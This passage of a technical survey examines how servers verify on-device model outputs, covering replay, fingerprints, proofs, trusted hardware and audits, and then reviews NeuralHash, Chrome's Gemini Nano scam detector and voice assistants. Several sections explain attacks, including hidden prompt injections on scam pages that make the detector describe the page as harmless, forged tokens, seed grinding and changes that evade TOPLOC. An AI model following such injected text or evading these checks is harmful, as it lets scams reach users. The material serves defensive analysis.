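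Evidence from actual devices is mixed. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports bit-identical results for 8-bit image classifiers across different ARM processors, the type in most phones. The results stopped matching at one instruction on x86 processors, which many servers use. Chen says a likely reason is that some x86 code adds pairs of products in 16 bits, where totals are cut off at 32,767. A phone that ran the model correctly could therefore fail a replay because the server has a different type of processor. *MLVC* (2026) reports that even a single quantized layer gave different results on most combinations of device and software, and that no two graphics or neural processors matched exactly.

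Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, runs models without any floating point. A small Qwen model run this way gave identical output on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor. The method is a poor fit for phones because the integers take up too much space. For a model with 107 billion parameters they fill 427 GB, or 4 bytes per parameter, which is eight times the size of a 4-bit copy.

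Without an exact match, the server has to set a tolerance, and how large it must be depends heavily on the reference used. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested a cheap neural processor in *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*. The processor converts texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that a device compares to find the document that best answers a question. To accept 99.9% of the processor's honest 8-bit results, a check against full-precision embeddings would have to tolerate an angle of about 38° between the two lists. An attacker working within that tolerance could displace the correct document for essentially every query. In a test on another embedding model, an attack within the same tolerance cut correct answers from 75% to 35%.

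Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that a chip gave identical results across repeated runs, three batch sizes and a restart, so comparing its output with its own earlier output needed no tolerance. They had only one chip and could not test whether two would match. In their setup, the device checks embeddings that a publisher supplies. A server that checks a phone's 8-bit output against the full-precision model would have the same problem, which is a strong reason to keep the compressed build.

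### Replaying a text with a shared seed

Language models add another difficulty because they usually draw each token at random, so someone who controls the phone can choose a token and claim that it came up by chance. Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR rules this out by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values.

Many systems draw a token by adding a random number *gᵢ* to the model's score *ℓᵢ* for each token and choosing the largest total. If the server knows the seed, it can compute the same random numbers. It runs the model over the finished text, finds the token *t̂* it would have drawn at each position, and compares it with the reported token *t*:

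$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t} + T g_{t})$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Here is an example with three tokens and *T* = 1:

| Token | Model's score | Shared random number | Total | *δ* if the device reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The server could not reject any of these tokens without the seed, since the model gives A a probability of 56%, B 34% and C 9%. With the seed, only B is correct. Rounding noise might make an honest device report A if the totals for A and B were nearly tied, but would hardly ever close a gap of 1.8.

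Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Honest runs matched the server on more than 98% of tokens. When the provider secretly used a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model, the average score over 300 tokens separated its output from honest output with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This result shows that the full model would be a poor reference for a phone that is supposed to run the 4-bit copy, because the server would flag an honest phone after one or two replies.

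Smaller changes took more text to detect. Detecting 8-bit compression of the attention cache, which stores values for earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A simpler test, which ignores the seed and measures only how likely the tokens are, was easy to fool. An attacker could adjust the temperature so that a 4-bit copy's text looked as probable as the original's, and the test then did little better than chance.

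Averaging token scores works well for detecting constant tampering, but less well for detecting a single forged token. Suppose malware changes the first token of a reply from a refusal to agreement and lets the model generate the other 299 normally. The server scores each token given the text before it, so the later tokens all look correct. A score of 1.8 for the forged token adds only 0.006 to the average. The operator should therefore check the largest score as well as the average. If the phone and server can reproduce each other's arithmetic exactly, any score above zero is evidence of a fault or tampering.

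The server also has to choose the seed, after the phone has committed to the prompt. In the example, about one seed in 11 produces C, so a phone that chooses its own seed can try seeds until it gets C. A server-chosen seed would also stop a phone that drafts text for speculative decoding from picking tokens while claiming to draw them at random.

A replay takes less time than generating the text because the server can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a replay uses about 1% of the resources of the original run. The saving matters less to an operator whose server is already much faster than the phone. The larger drawback is the loss of privacy, since the server needs the whole prompt.

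### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Two different models often choose the same token, so a token is weak evidence of what the device computed. The model's internal values are stronger evidence, but there are too many to send. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the last layer's values for 32 tokens take up 262 KB. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to a 258-byte fingerprint.

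Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding noise affects these least. It fits a polynomial through the 128 points given by each value and its position, and sends the coefficients as a fingerprint. The server runs the model over the same text and checks whether its own largest values fit the polynomial. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs on different graphics cards and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67.

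Low precision was harder to detect. Ong and colleagues' method always rejected 16-bit runs when the server recomputed them at 32 bits, but the gap between 8-bit and 16-bit runs was small. Karvonen and colleagues found that no single threshold could reliably detect quantization across all models.

Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the internal values by a random matrix that the phone and server share. This squeezes thousands of values into as few as two while roughly preserving the distance between any two lists. It detected a 4-bit copy from just two tokens, again with an AUC above 0.999. The bytes per token needed to detect 8-bit compression of the attention cache with an AUC of 0.999 were:

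| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B, same type of graphics processor | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B, different types | 7.25 | 32 |

Both fingerprints are tiny compared with a photograph. But for Qwen, the fingerprint had to be at least 25 times as large when the hardware differed. A phone and a server differ more than two data-centre chips do.

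A valid fingerprint shows that the model produces these internal values when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. Malware can write any reply, run the agreed model over it, and send a correct fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could do the same with text from a smaller model. A cloud company that wants to save computation has less reason to do this, because it still has to run the large model once over the text. That computation wouldn't deter an attacker who wants the phone to give a particular answer. Fingerprints on a phone therefore need to be combined with a shared seed.

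An attacker can also target the fingerprint. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes small changes inside the model that alter the answer while keeping the last layer's largest values within TOPLOC's limits. These changes go undetected because TOPLOC checks only one layer.

### Freivalds' random check

Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a server can check a product without recomputing it. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1977. Suppose the phone has to multiply two matrices *A* and *B*, and reports *C*:

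$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. The server picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For *r* = (1, 1), *Br* is (11, 15), so *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93). But *Cr* is (41, 94), so the reported product is wrong. For *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the error is in the second column and this *r* multiplies that column by zero. Each random *r* exposes a wrong product with probability at least one half, whatever the error. After 20 independent tries, the chance of missing a wrong product is less than one in a million.

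Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one check takes 50 million. The check does not reduce computation when a language model writes one token at a time, because the model then multiplies each weight matrix *W* by a single list of numbers *x*, which takes as little computation as the check. The server can make the check faster by choosing a secret *r* in advance and storing *r*ᵀ*W*. It then only has to compare *r*ᵀ*y* with (*r*ᵀ*W*)*x* for each reported result *y*. If the phone obtains *r*, it can construct errors that pass the check.

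Freivalds' check suits integer models, because floating-point results would need a tolerance. It covers only the matrix products, so the server has to check the steps between them separately. The phone also has to send the inputs and outputs of every product, which is far more data than the answer itself. For a single phone, the server would usually do better to run the small model again. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) implements the check only as a separate diagnostic, not as part of its verification system.

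### Disputes within a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, because results from honest machines will differ slightly. The operator runs the model and commits to its result, which others have a limited time to challenge. A challenger repeats the computation and starts a dispute if the difference is too large. The operator then divides the computation into parts, and the challenger names the first part whose output is outside the tolerance. They repeat this process on that part until one operation remains. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, this takes three rounds.

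A referee can settle the last step by checking the result against the largest error that floating-point rules allow, or a small committee can check it against limits based on differences measured on real hardware. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. Yao and colleagues attacked their own system by adding small errors after each operation. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, but up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded when only the theoretical limit applied. The system added 0.3% to the model's running time when nobody raised a dispute.

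An operator who trusts its own server doesn't need a committee, or the honest majority of verifiers that Wang and colleagues assume in VeriLLM. Dispute protocols make more sense between parties who distrust each other, such as a driver and an insurer who disagree about what a dashboard camera recognized. Narrowing a difference to one operation could also help an engineer find a fault in a phone's software.

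An attacker who controls both the phone and the input can exploit the check's tolerance by finding an input on which the top two scores are almost tied, then changing the answer with an error small enough to pass. By the margin condition, the operator can prevent this by refusing to certify any answer whose margin is no more than twice the largest score error the check accepts. The answer can also change without tampering, since *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) notes that one model can give the same input different labels on different hardware.

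### Cryptographic and sampled proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the server check the phone's answer without repeating the computation. The phone would translate the model into equations and prove that its answer satisfies them. A zero-knowledge proof would also keep the user's input secret, which none of the replay methods can do.

Generating a proof still takes far too much computation for a phone. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. They multiplied the time for one token by 2,000, which probably overestimates the total. Lim and Yong found that proving time depends largely on the number of parameters. Doubling a very short text from 8 to 16 tokens raised it only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, but those times are still long for a model with just 1.1 billion parameters.

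Lim and Yong shorten proving time by proving only part of each run. They divide the model into chunks, and the prover first commits to the values that pass between them. The verifier then picks some chunks at random, and the prover proves those plus the first and last. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed for all 47. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, run on a machine with 2 TB of memory, proving five of 163 chunks took 21 minutes and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

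In the 70-billion-parameter run, the verifier picked three of the 161 chunks between the first and last, so it had a 1.9% chance of detecting a single false chunk among them. If the same fault recurred, a 95% chance of detecting it would take 160 independent audits. If the prover can work out the choice of chunks from its own commitment, it can change the commitment until the sample misses the false chunk. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The server therefore has to choose the chunks after the phone has committed.

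Lim and Yong's proofs apply to an integer version of the model. In their tests, this version chose the same next token as the floating-point original at about 85% of 334,705 positions. At the other 15%, a valid proof would certify a token that the original would not have chosen. Similarly, a proof about a phone's compressed copy doesn't cover the server model.

Proofs also put most of the work on the phone, which has less computing power than the server. A server that can see the input can rerun the small model with much less computation than a proof requires. The remaining reason to use a proof on a phone is privacy, but Lim and Yong's prototype is not zero-knowledge.

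### Trusted hardware

Replays and fingerprints cannot detect malware that uploads a harmless photograph in place of the one the phone acted on. Only hardware that controls both the camera and the computation can show that the answer came from the picture the camera took.

Kiri and colleagues' system, VECODI, does this on small ARM chips. TrustZone, a feature of these chips, separates a protected "Secure World" from ordinary software. The Secure World has only tens of kilobytes of memory, far too little for most models, so they run the model in ordinary memory and have a small amount of protected code lock that memory against other software. The locked program reads the camera directly, so malware cannot replace the picture before it reaches the model. Keeping the model's code out of the Secure World means that 95.6% less code has to be trusted than in earlier designs. The extra 0.83 milliseconds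 mentioned earlier was 0.07% of the running time, so each run took more than a second.

These figures come from a development board with a single-core chip. A phone runs much larger models and often uses a separate neural processor, which the protection would have to cover too.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. Kiri and colleagues assume that the Secure World has no vulnerabilities, and they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing or power use, and fault injection, which disturbs the chip to cause errors. Wang and colleagues list cache-timing attacks, a type of side channel, as a known weakness of trusted hardware. An attacker who obtains the key that signs the proofs can sign any answer, and the server will not detect it. These exclusions are reasonable against malware that arrives over the internet, but they are a serious problem when the attacker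 is the phone's owner, who can open the phone and take as much time as they like. Yao and colleagues add that trusted hardware requires trusting a single manufacturer.

An attacker can also hold a screen in front of the phone's camera without tampering with the phone. The hardware then correctly certifies a picture of the screen.

### How many answers to audit

As with escalation, the operator can have the server check a random sample of answers. If the server audits a share *r* of answers, and an audit recognizes a false answer with probability *p*, the chance of catching a phone that cheats *k* times is

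$$1 - (1 - rp)^k$$

Suppose the server audits 1% of answers and recognizes every false one it checks. It then has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching a phone that sends 300 false answers, but only a 1% chance of catching one that sends a single false answer to approve a payment or unlock a door. If the server instead recognized only 1.9% of the false answers it checked, the detection rate in Lim and Yong's largest test, the phone would have to send about 16,000 false answers before the chance of catching it reached 95%.

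Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE around frequent cheating. They assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests, because it would save little otherwise. If each audit of a false answer has only a 1% chance of recognizing it, about 3,000 random audits are enough to catch such a company with 95% probability:

$$N = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000$$

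In tests, an audit detected between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies and at least 42% of those from a smaller model. Normal operation slowed by no more than 1%, but producing the evidence for one audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it. The method assumes that cheating is frequent, which is reasonable for a company trying to cut costs but not for malware that waits for one valuable moment.

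The phone must not be able to predict which answers the server will audit, or to change the recorded input or seed afterwards. One solution is for the phone to send a hash of the input and seed with each answer and upload the input only when the server asks for it. This adds a few dozen bytes per answer and keeps most inputs private. Malware can still hash a false input, and preventing that again requires trusted hardware. The operator also has to treat a refusal to upload as a failed audit, or a tampered phone will evade audits by reporting that the file is lost.

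Audits deter cheating only if there is a penalty. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a language model with the help of strangers' computers. The project used TOPLOC to check their work, rewarded valid batches and penalized invalid ones, and could save time by checking only a random sample. The operator of a phone service could block a phone that fails a check. That would matter to the phone's owner, but it would do little against malware that has already achieved its purpose.

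Unless the comparison is exact, false alarms can outnumber true ones here too. A second audit would clear most of the false alarms if the errors were random, but a phone with an unusual chip might fail every audit.

### A valid proof of a wrong answer

The operator learns most by running both references on an audited input and comparing each with the phone's answer:

| Compressed build on the server | Full server model | What probably happened |
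|---|---|---|
| matches | same answer | The phone ran the agreed model, and the answer is right or a shared error. |
| matches | different answer | The phone ran the agreed model, and compression changed the answer, by chance or because of an attack. |
| does not match | either | Somebody tampered with the phone or the input, or there is a bug or numerical noise. |

Running the compressed build distinguishes dishonesty by the phone from the ordinary disagreements that cause many false alarms in a live comparison, but it cannot identify an adversarial input. If an honest phone labeled Hao and colleagues' altered pineapple image "cairn", its answer would pass every execution check, and only comparison with the full model would reveal the mistake. If an attack makes the full model answer "cairn" as well, the wrong answer passes both checks.

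## What deployed products do

No company described here has said that it runs both the compressed build and the full model on sampled inputs, although an operator could learn a great deal from doing so. In Apple's plan for finding abuse images, Google Chrome's scam detector and cloud-checked voice assistants, the device instead reports something, usually a possible match or a threat, and the server examines the report by another method. The server can therefore correct many of the device's false alarms but few of its misses.

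### Apple's second hash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. The first step would run on the phone, where a neural network called NeuralHash would turn each picture into a 96-bit *perceptual* hash. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or crops the picture, whereas the file hashes used for signing change completely if a single bit changes. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac. It has 1.8 million parameters and reduces each picture to 128 numbers. Each of the 96 bits records which side of a fixed plane those numbers fall on.

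Apple (2021) described the other steps in a security review of the plan. The phone would compare each hash with an encrypted database of known images, without learning the result, and attach an encrypted voucher to the photo. Apple's server could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account exceeded a threshold, initially 30 matches. The server would then run a second, independent perceptual hash on the low-resolution copy of the photo in each opened voucher. If the second hash also matched, a human reviewer would look at the copies before Apple reported anyone.

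The threshold protects well against accidental false matches. In Apple's test, 100 million ordinary photographs produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million and aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. If false matches are independent, a threshold of 30 meets that target even for a library of five million photos. But an attacker's false matches are not independent, because someone who can forge one can forge 31 and send them all to the same person.

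Matching hashes were easy to forge. Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for the secret database and tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each had the same hash as a dog picture. They succeeded with 90.8% of them, after an average of about 1,200 small adjustments per picture, and the changes were often hard to see. They targeted the dog hash already closest to each picture's own, so the success rate for one particular target might be lower. They also found that slight changes, including ordinary image edits, could stop a picture from matching.

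Somebody created a NeuralHash collision in August 2021, before this study appeared. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple responded that people had analysed a generic version, not the final one for iCloud, and that a second, private algorithm on the server would verify matches. The second point is much stronger than the first, which is weak because the final version would also have run on phones, where researchers could extract it.

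### What a secret, different checker can catch

Apple added the second hash to reject pictures altered to match under NeuralHash. Unlike most of the server models in the laboratory experiments, this hash is not the full-precision original of the device's model, so there is less reason to expect an attack on one to work on the other. Also unlike them, it stays on the server, so an attacker cannot compute its gradients.

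The attacker would get almost no feedback either. The match result is not available on the phone, and the server does not return the result of the second hash. Fooling both hashes would mean building the pictures without being able to test them, which is much harder than attacking a model that can be queried a thousand times.

How well this works depends partly on how many matches the second hash has to confirm, which Apple did not specify. Suppose the hash wrongly accepts 1% of forged pictures, and the attacker plants 31. If one confirmed picture is enough to involve a reviewer, the attacker succeeds about 27% of the time (1 − 0.99³¹). If the hash has to confirm all 31, the chance is practically zero. Even in the first case, the reviewer would see a harmless picture and should dismiss it, so the attacker would mostly waste the reviewer's time.

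The design also keeps the database secret, but this offers less protection than it seems to. The technology blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that anyone who has an image they know to be in the database can compute its hash.

Apple designed the system so that its servers would learn nothing about pictures that NeuralHash failed to match, which means the second hash would never run on them. An offender who altered an abuse image until NeuralHash no longer matched it would therefore avoid the threshold, the second hash and the reviewer. Apple could have closed this gap by running the second hash on every photo, but that would have removed the privacy protection that running the first step on the phone was meant to provide.

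Secrecy also prevented outsiders from testing the second hash, the one part designed to resist attackers. Struppek and colleagues could measure NeuralHash because they had it, but no independent test of the second hash exists, so the public had to trust Apple's description of it.

The same Apple document describes a feature with no server check. A child's phone uses a classifier to detect sexually explicit pictures and warns the child before showing one, and Apple receives nothing. Apple argues that an adversarial picture would do little harm, since a child who opened it, or a parent who received a notification, would see that it was not explicit. This argument is reasonable for false alarms but doesn't cover an explicit picture altered to avoid the warning.

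### NeuralHash after the plan

Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022 after strong criticism of its privacy and security, so nobody measured the full system in use. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices and that its current purpose is undisclosed.

Researchers tested whether NeuralHash produces collisions without an attacker by hashing 202,599 celebrity photographs and checking which different-looking ones shared a hash. An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first collision after about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) pictures, but NeuralHash produced one after about 70,000. The same number of pictures without people produced no collisions, so the weakness seems to lie in how the network represents faces.

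Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the version on Macs with one that uses 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel repeated the test:

| Pictures | Collisions, 32-bit version | Collisions, 16-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 0 |
| Faces, not blurred | 12 | 12 |
| Whole picture lightly blurred | 12 | 50 |
| Only the face blurred | 6 | 90 |
| Whole picture moderately blurred | 126 | more than 500 |
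| Whole picture heavily blurred | 270 | more than 1,000 |

Apple also retrained the network for the new version, so lower precision may not be the cause. The result still supports repeating an audit whenever the model changes. It also supports testing more than one kind of picture, since a test on unblurred faces alone would have shown no difference.

The 12 collisions are consistent with Apple's three false matches in 100 million photographs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared every picture with every other, about 20 billion pairs in all, and roughly one pair in 1.7 billion collided. Apple compared ordinary photographs with a database of undisclosed size. Neither test measured how often family photographs full of faces would match that database. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions.

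Misses were far more common than collisions. Of at least 4,629 pictures that should have shared a hash with a near-identical one, 64.7% did not. The test counted only exact matches. Allowing near matches would lower this figure but produce more false matches. If a system sends only matches to the second hash, the second hash cannot correct a miss. Many of these misses happened without anyone trying to cause them.

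### Chrome's scam detector

Google's design is in use. Since Chrome 137, released in May 2025, the desktop browser has used Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's computer, to help recognise fake technical-support pages. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe the sequence:

1. A page does something typical of these scams, such as using a browser function that locks the keyboard.
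2. Chrome gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano and asks it for security signals. According to Google's release notes, these include the brand the page names and a summary of its intent.
3. Chrome sends the signals to Safe Browsing, Google's server-side service for dangerous sites.
4. Safe Browsing combines them with other information about the site and gives the verdict. If the page is probably a scam, Chrome shows a warning.

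Google put the model on the device so that it could read the page the user actually received. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so Google's crawlers often don't find it in time. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and users a different one.

The server has difficulty checking the on-device model's work. In the process that Bawa and colleagues describe, Safe Browsing receives the model's signals about the page rather than running a larger model on the page itself. If the on-device model misreads the page, the server receives incorrect signals and has to rely on its other information, which may be limited for a site that is a few minutes old. This process checks the model less well than live comparison would, but it checks the site better, because an attacker who controls the page's text does not control everything Google knows about the address.

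An attacker could mislead the system at several points, and the simplest is the trigger. If a page avoids the behaviour that starts the check, it never reaches the model or the server. The laboratory attacks exploited the same weakness by causing confident mistakes on the device, which were then not sent to the server. Avoiding the trigger has a real drawback for the scammer, who has to give up some of the tricks that frighten victims.

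The page can also contain a prompt injection. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested this against phishing detectors built on language models and found it effective in controlled experiments, on existing systems and with real phishing sites. The attacker benefits because the model can read text that is invisible to a visitor, which the paper calls perceptual asymmetry. Suppose a fake virus warning contains hidden instructions to describe the page as a software manual. If the model follows them, the user sees the warning, but Google's server receives "software manual".

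Bawa and colleagues say Google is studying potential exploits including prompt injection and "timing bypass", which presumably means showing the harmful content after the model has read the page. Google has not published how often either succeeds. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* found that attackers could readily get around browsers' earlier on-device phishing detection by changing a page's content.

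On Android, an attacker who fools the on-device visual detector can also avoid the server check that follows it. According to Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), Chrome asks Safe Browsing for a final verdict when the device has detected a scam from the page's visual features. The server can then overrule a false alarm, but this process sends it no request when the detector misses a scam. The desktop version is safer in this respect because, once the trigger has fired, Chrome sends the signals to the server even if the model found the page harmless.

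Chrome's attackers also get feedback that Apple's would have lacked. A scammer who doesn't know the server's secret rules can still open a page in an ordinary copy of Chrome with the right settings, see whether the warning appears, and change the page until it doesn't. Google could make this harder by varying or delaying its verdicts, but a late warning is of little use to someone already on the phone with the scammer.

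Both versions send signals only for users who have chosen Chrome's Enhanced Protection setting. Other users benefit indirectly, because Google adds newly found scam sites to the blocklists that protect them. A page that misleads the on-device model can therefore put other users at risk as well as the one who opened it.

Scam detection was still in Chrome in 2026. The Android version arrived with Chrome 145, and Google's *Model management in Chrome* lists scam detection among the features that can cause the browser to download Gemini Nano. Computers that don't meet the hardware requirements don't get the model, and Android Authority (2026) reported in May that Google was rolling out a setting to turn off and remove the model. A server that depends on signals from the device needs another way to protect users who don't have the model.

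### Voice assistants

Some smart speakers have used a two-stage check for years. A small model on the speaker listens for the wake word, such as "Alexa". When it detects the word, the speaker starts sending audio to the company's servers, where a larger model checks whether somebody said it. If the larger model doesn't detect the word, the speaker stops sending audio and goes back to waiting for it.

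Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, played television programmes, news and other recordings to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. They found hundreds of sounds that woke a speaker by accident, and some also passed the cloud check. These shared errors are unsurprising, even if the two models are not copies of each other, because both have the same task and a phrase that closely resembles the wake word is difficult for either.

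The researchers also crafted triggers by searching a pronouncing dictionary for words that sound like the wake word, which required no access to either model. This attack is much simpler than PGD, and a person in the room can hear it, but a television advertisement could play the triggers in many homes.

When the cloud check rejected a sound, the speaker stayed silent and its light came on briefly, but a few seconds of audio had already reached the company. The server can therefore prevent a wrong response but not the loss of privacy. It also cannot correct the error when a crafted noise stops the speaker from recognising its wake word, because the speaker then sends no audio to the cloud for the larger model to check.

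These measurements are six years old, and manufacturers have since changed their models. There seems to be no newer public count of how many sounds the cloud check stopped and how many it let through, for either accidental or deliberate triggers.

### Different phones, different answers

Phones differ in how they process photographs before a model runs, a difficulty that most laboratory comparisons avoid by giving both models the same image file. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021) ran the same image classifier on several kinds of phone with nearly identical photographs. On 14% to 17% of the images, at least one phone gave a different answer from the others. Much of this came from how each phone processed the camera's raw signal and compressed the picture.

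An operator could try to detect attacks by comparing one phone's answer with another's. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a disagreement rate of 14% would produce about 140 false alarms for each attack. A server can avoid most of these false alarms by running its model on the same pixels the device's model received. If the phone classifies the camera image but uploads a compressed copy, the compression will cause some disagreements between the two models.

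Because of this variation, a sticker or printed picture tuned to one phone's camera may fail on another. The variation doesn't affect an attacker who uploads an image file, as in most of the experiments on DIVA and PGD, because the file bypasses the camera.

### What the reviews of 2026 found

Several of the studies collected by Tsiatsikas and colleagues examine apps in real use and show that attackers can often obtain the device's model. One tool converted 92.6% of 244 real models from a phone format into one that allows gradient attacks. PGD then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without access to the model. Most of the experiments above assume that an attacker can read the device model, and these results support that assumption.

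Another study changed the code that prepares the picture for the model, without changing the model itself, and compromised 81.56% of the 320 apps it tested. Signing the model file does not protect against this attack, and an execution check helps only if it also covers the steps between the camera and the model.

Of the 44 defence studies, 27 protect the developer's intellectual property and ten protect private data, while only three address the integrity of the results. Tsiatsikas and colleagues sort the methods into five groups: splitting the model, controlling access to it, disguising it, improving protected hardware, and extending that hardware. In none of these groups is the method a server that checks the device's answers. Their search excluded work that dealt only with servers, which may partly explain the gap, but that rule would not have excluded a scheme that joins a device to a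 server.

Huang and colleagues, who reviewed language models on edge devices, point out that compression makes one attack on memory more damaging. Electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells can flip a single bit. In a 4-bit weight, one flip can change the value by half or reverse its sign. In the usual format for signed integers, for example, flipping the top bit of 7 gives −1, which would turn a weight of 0.70 into −0.10 on the grid used earlier. The digitally signed model file in the phone's storage would be intact, so only a check on the running computation could reveal the change.

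They also propose a score to help developers choose a compressed model. It weighs accuracy, resistance to jailbreaks and privacy against energy, memory and speed. The score does not include agreement with the original model, so two compressed models could get the same score even if one disagreed with the server far more often.

### What companies can count, and what they cannot

Deployed systems produce good evidence about false alarms because people complain about them. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's report of a 0.12% false-positive rate, after appeals, for its detection of abuse images in 2024. That figure depends on people appealing and reviewers looking again. Nobody appeals when a system misses an image, and an attacker whose scam page gets through has good reason not to report it.

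Public evidence of how these products perform under attack is very uneven. Researchers have attacked NeuralHash thoroughly, but only by itself. No one, including Apple, has published a test of forged pictures against NeuralHash and the second hash together. For Chrome, no one has published the share of misleading pages that fool Gemini Nano, or the share of those that Safe Browsing still stops. The best measurements of voice assistants use sounds that nobody intended as an attack.

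Google could produce some of the missing numbers with existing technology. It could build scam pages designed to mislead the on-device model, open them in ordinary copies of Chrome, and separately record whether the trigger fired, what the model output, and what verdict the server returned. A random sample of pages on which the trigger did not fire would be just as useful, but users would have to agree to upload them. Without such a sample, the server has no regular way to find pages that the on-device check missed.
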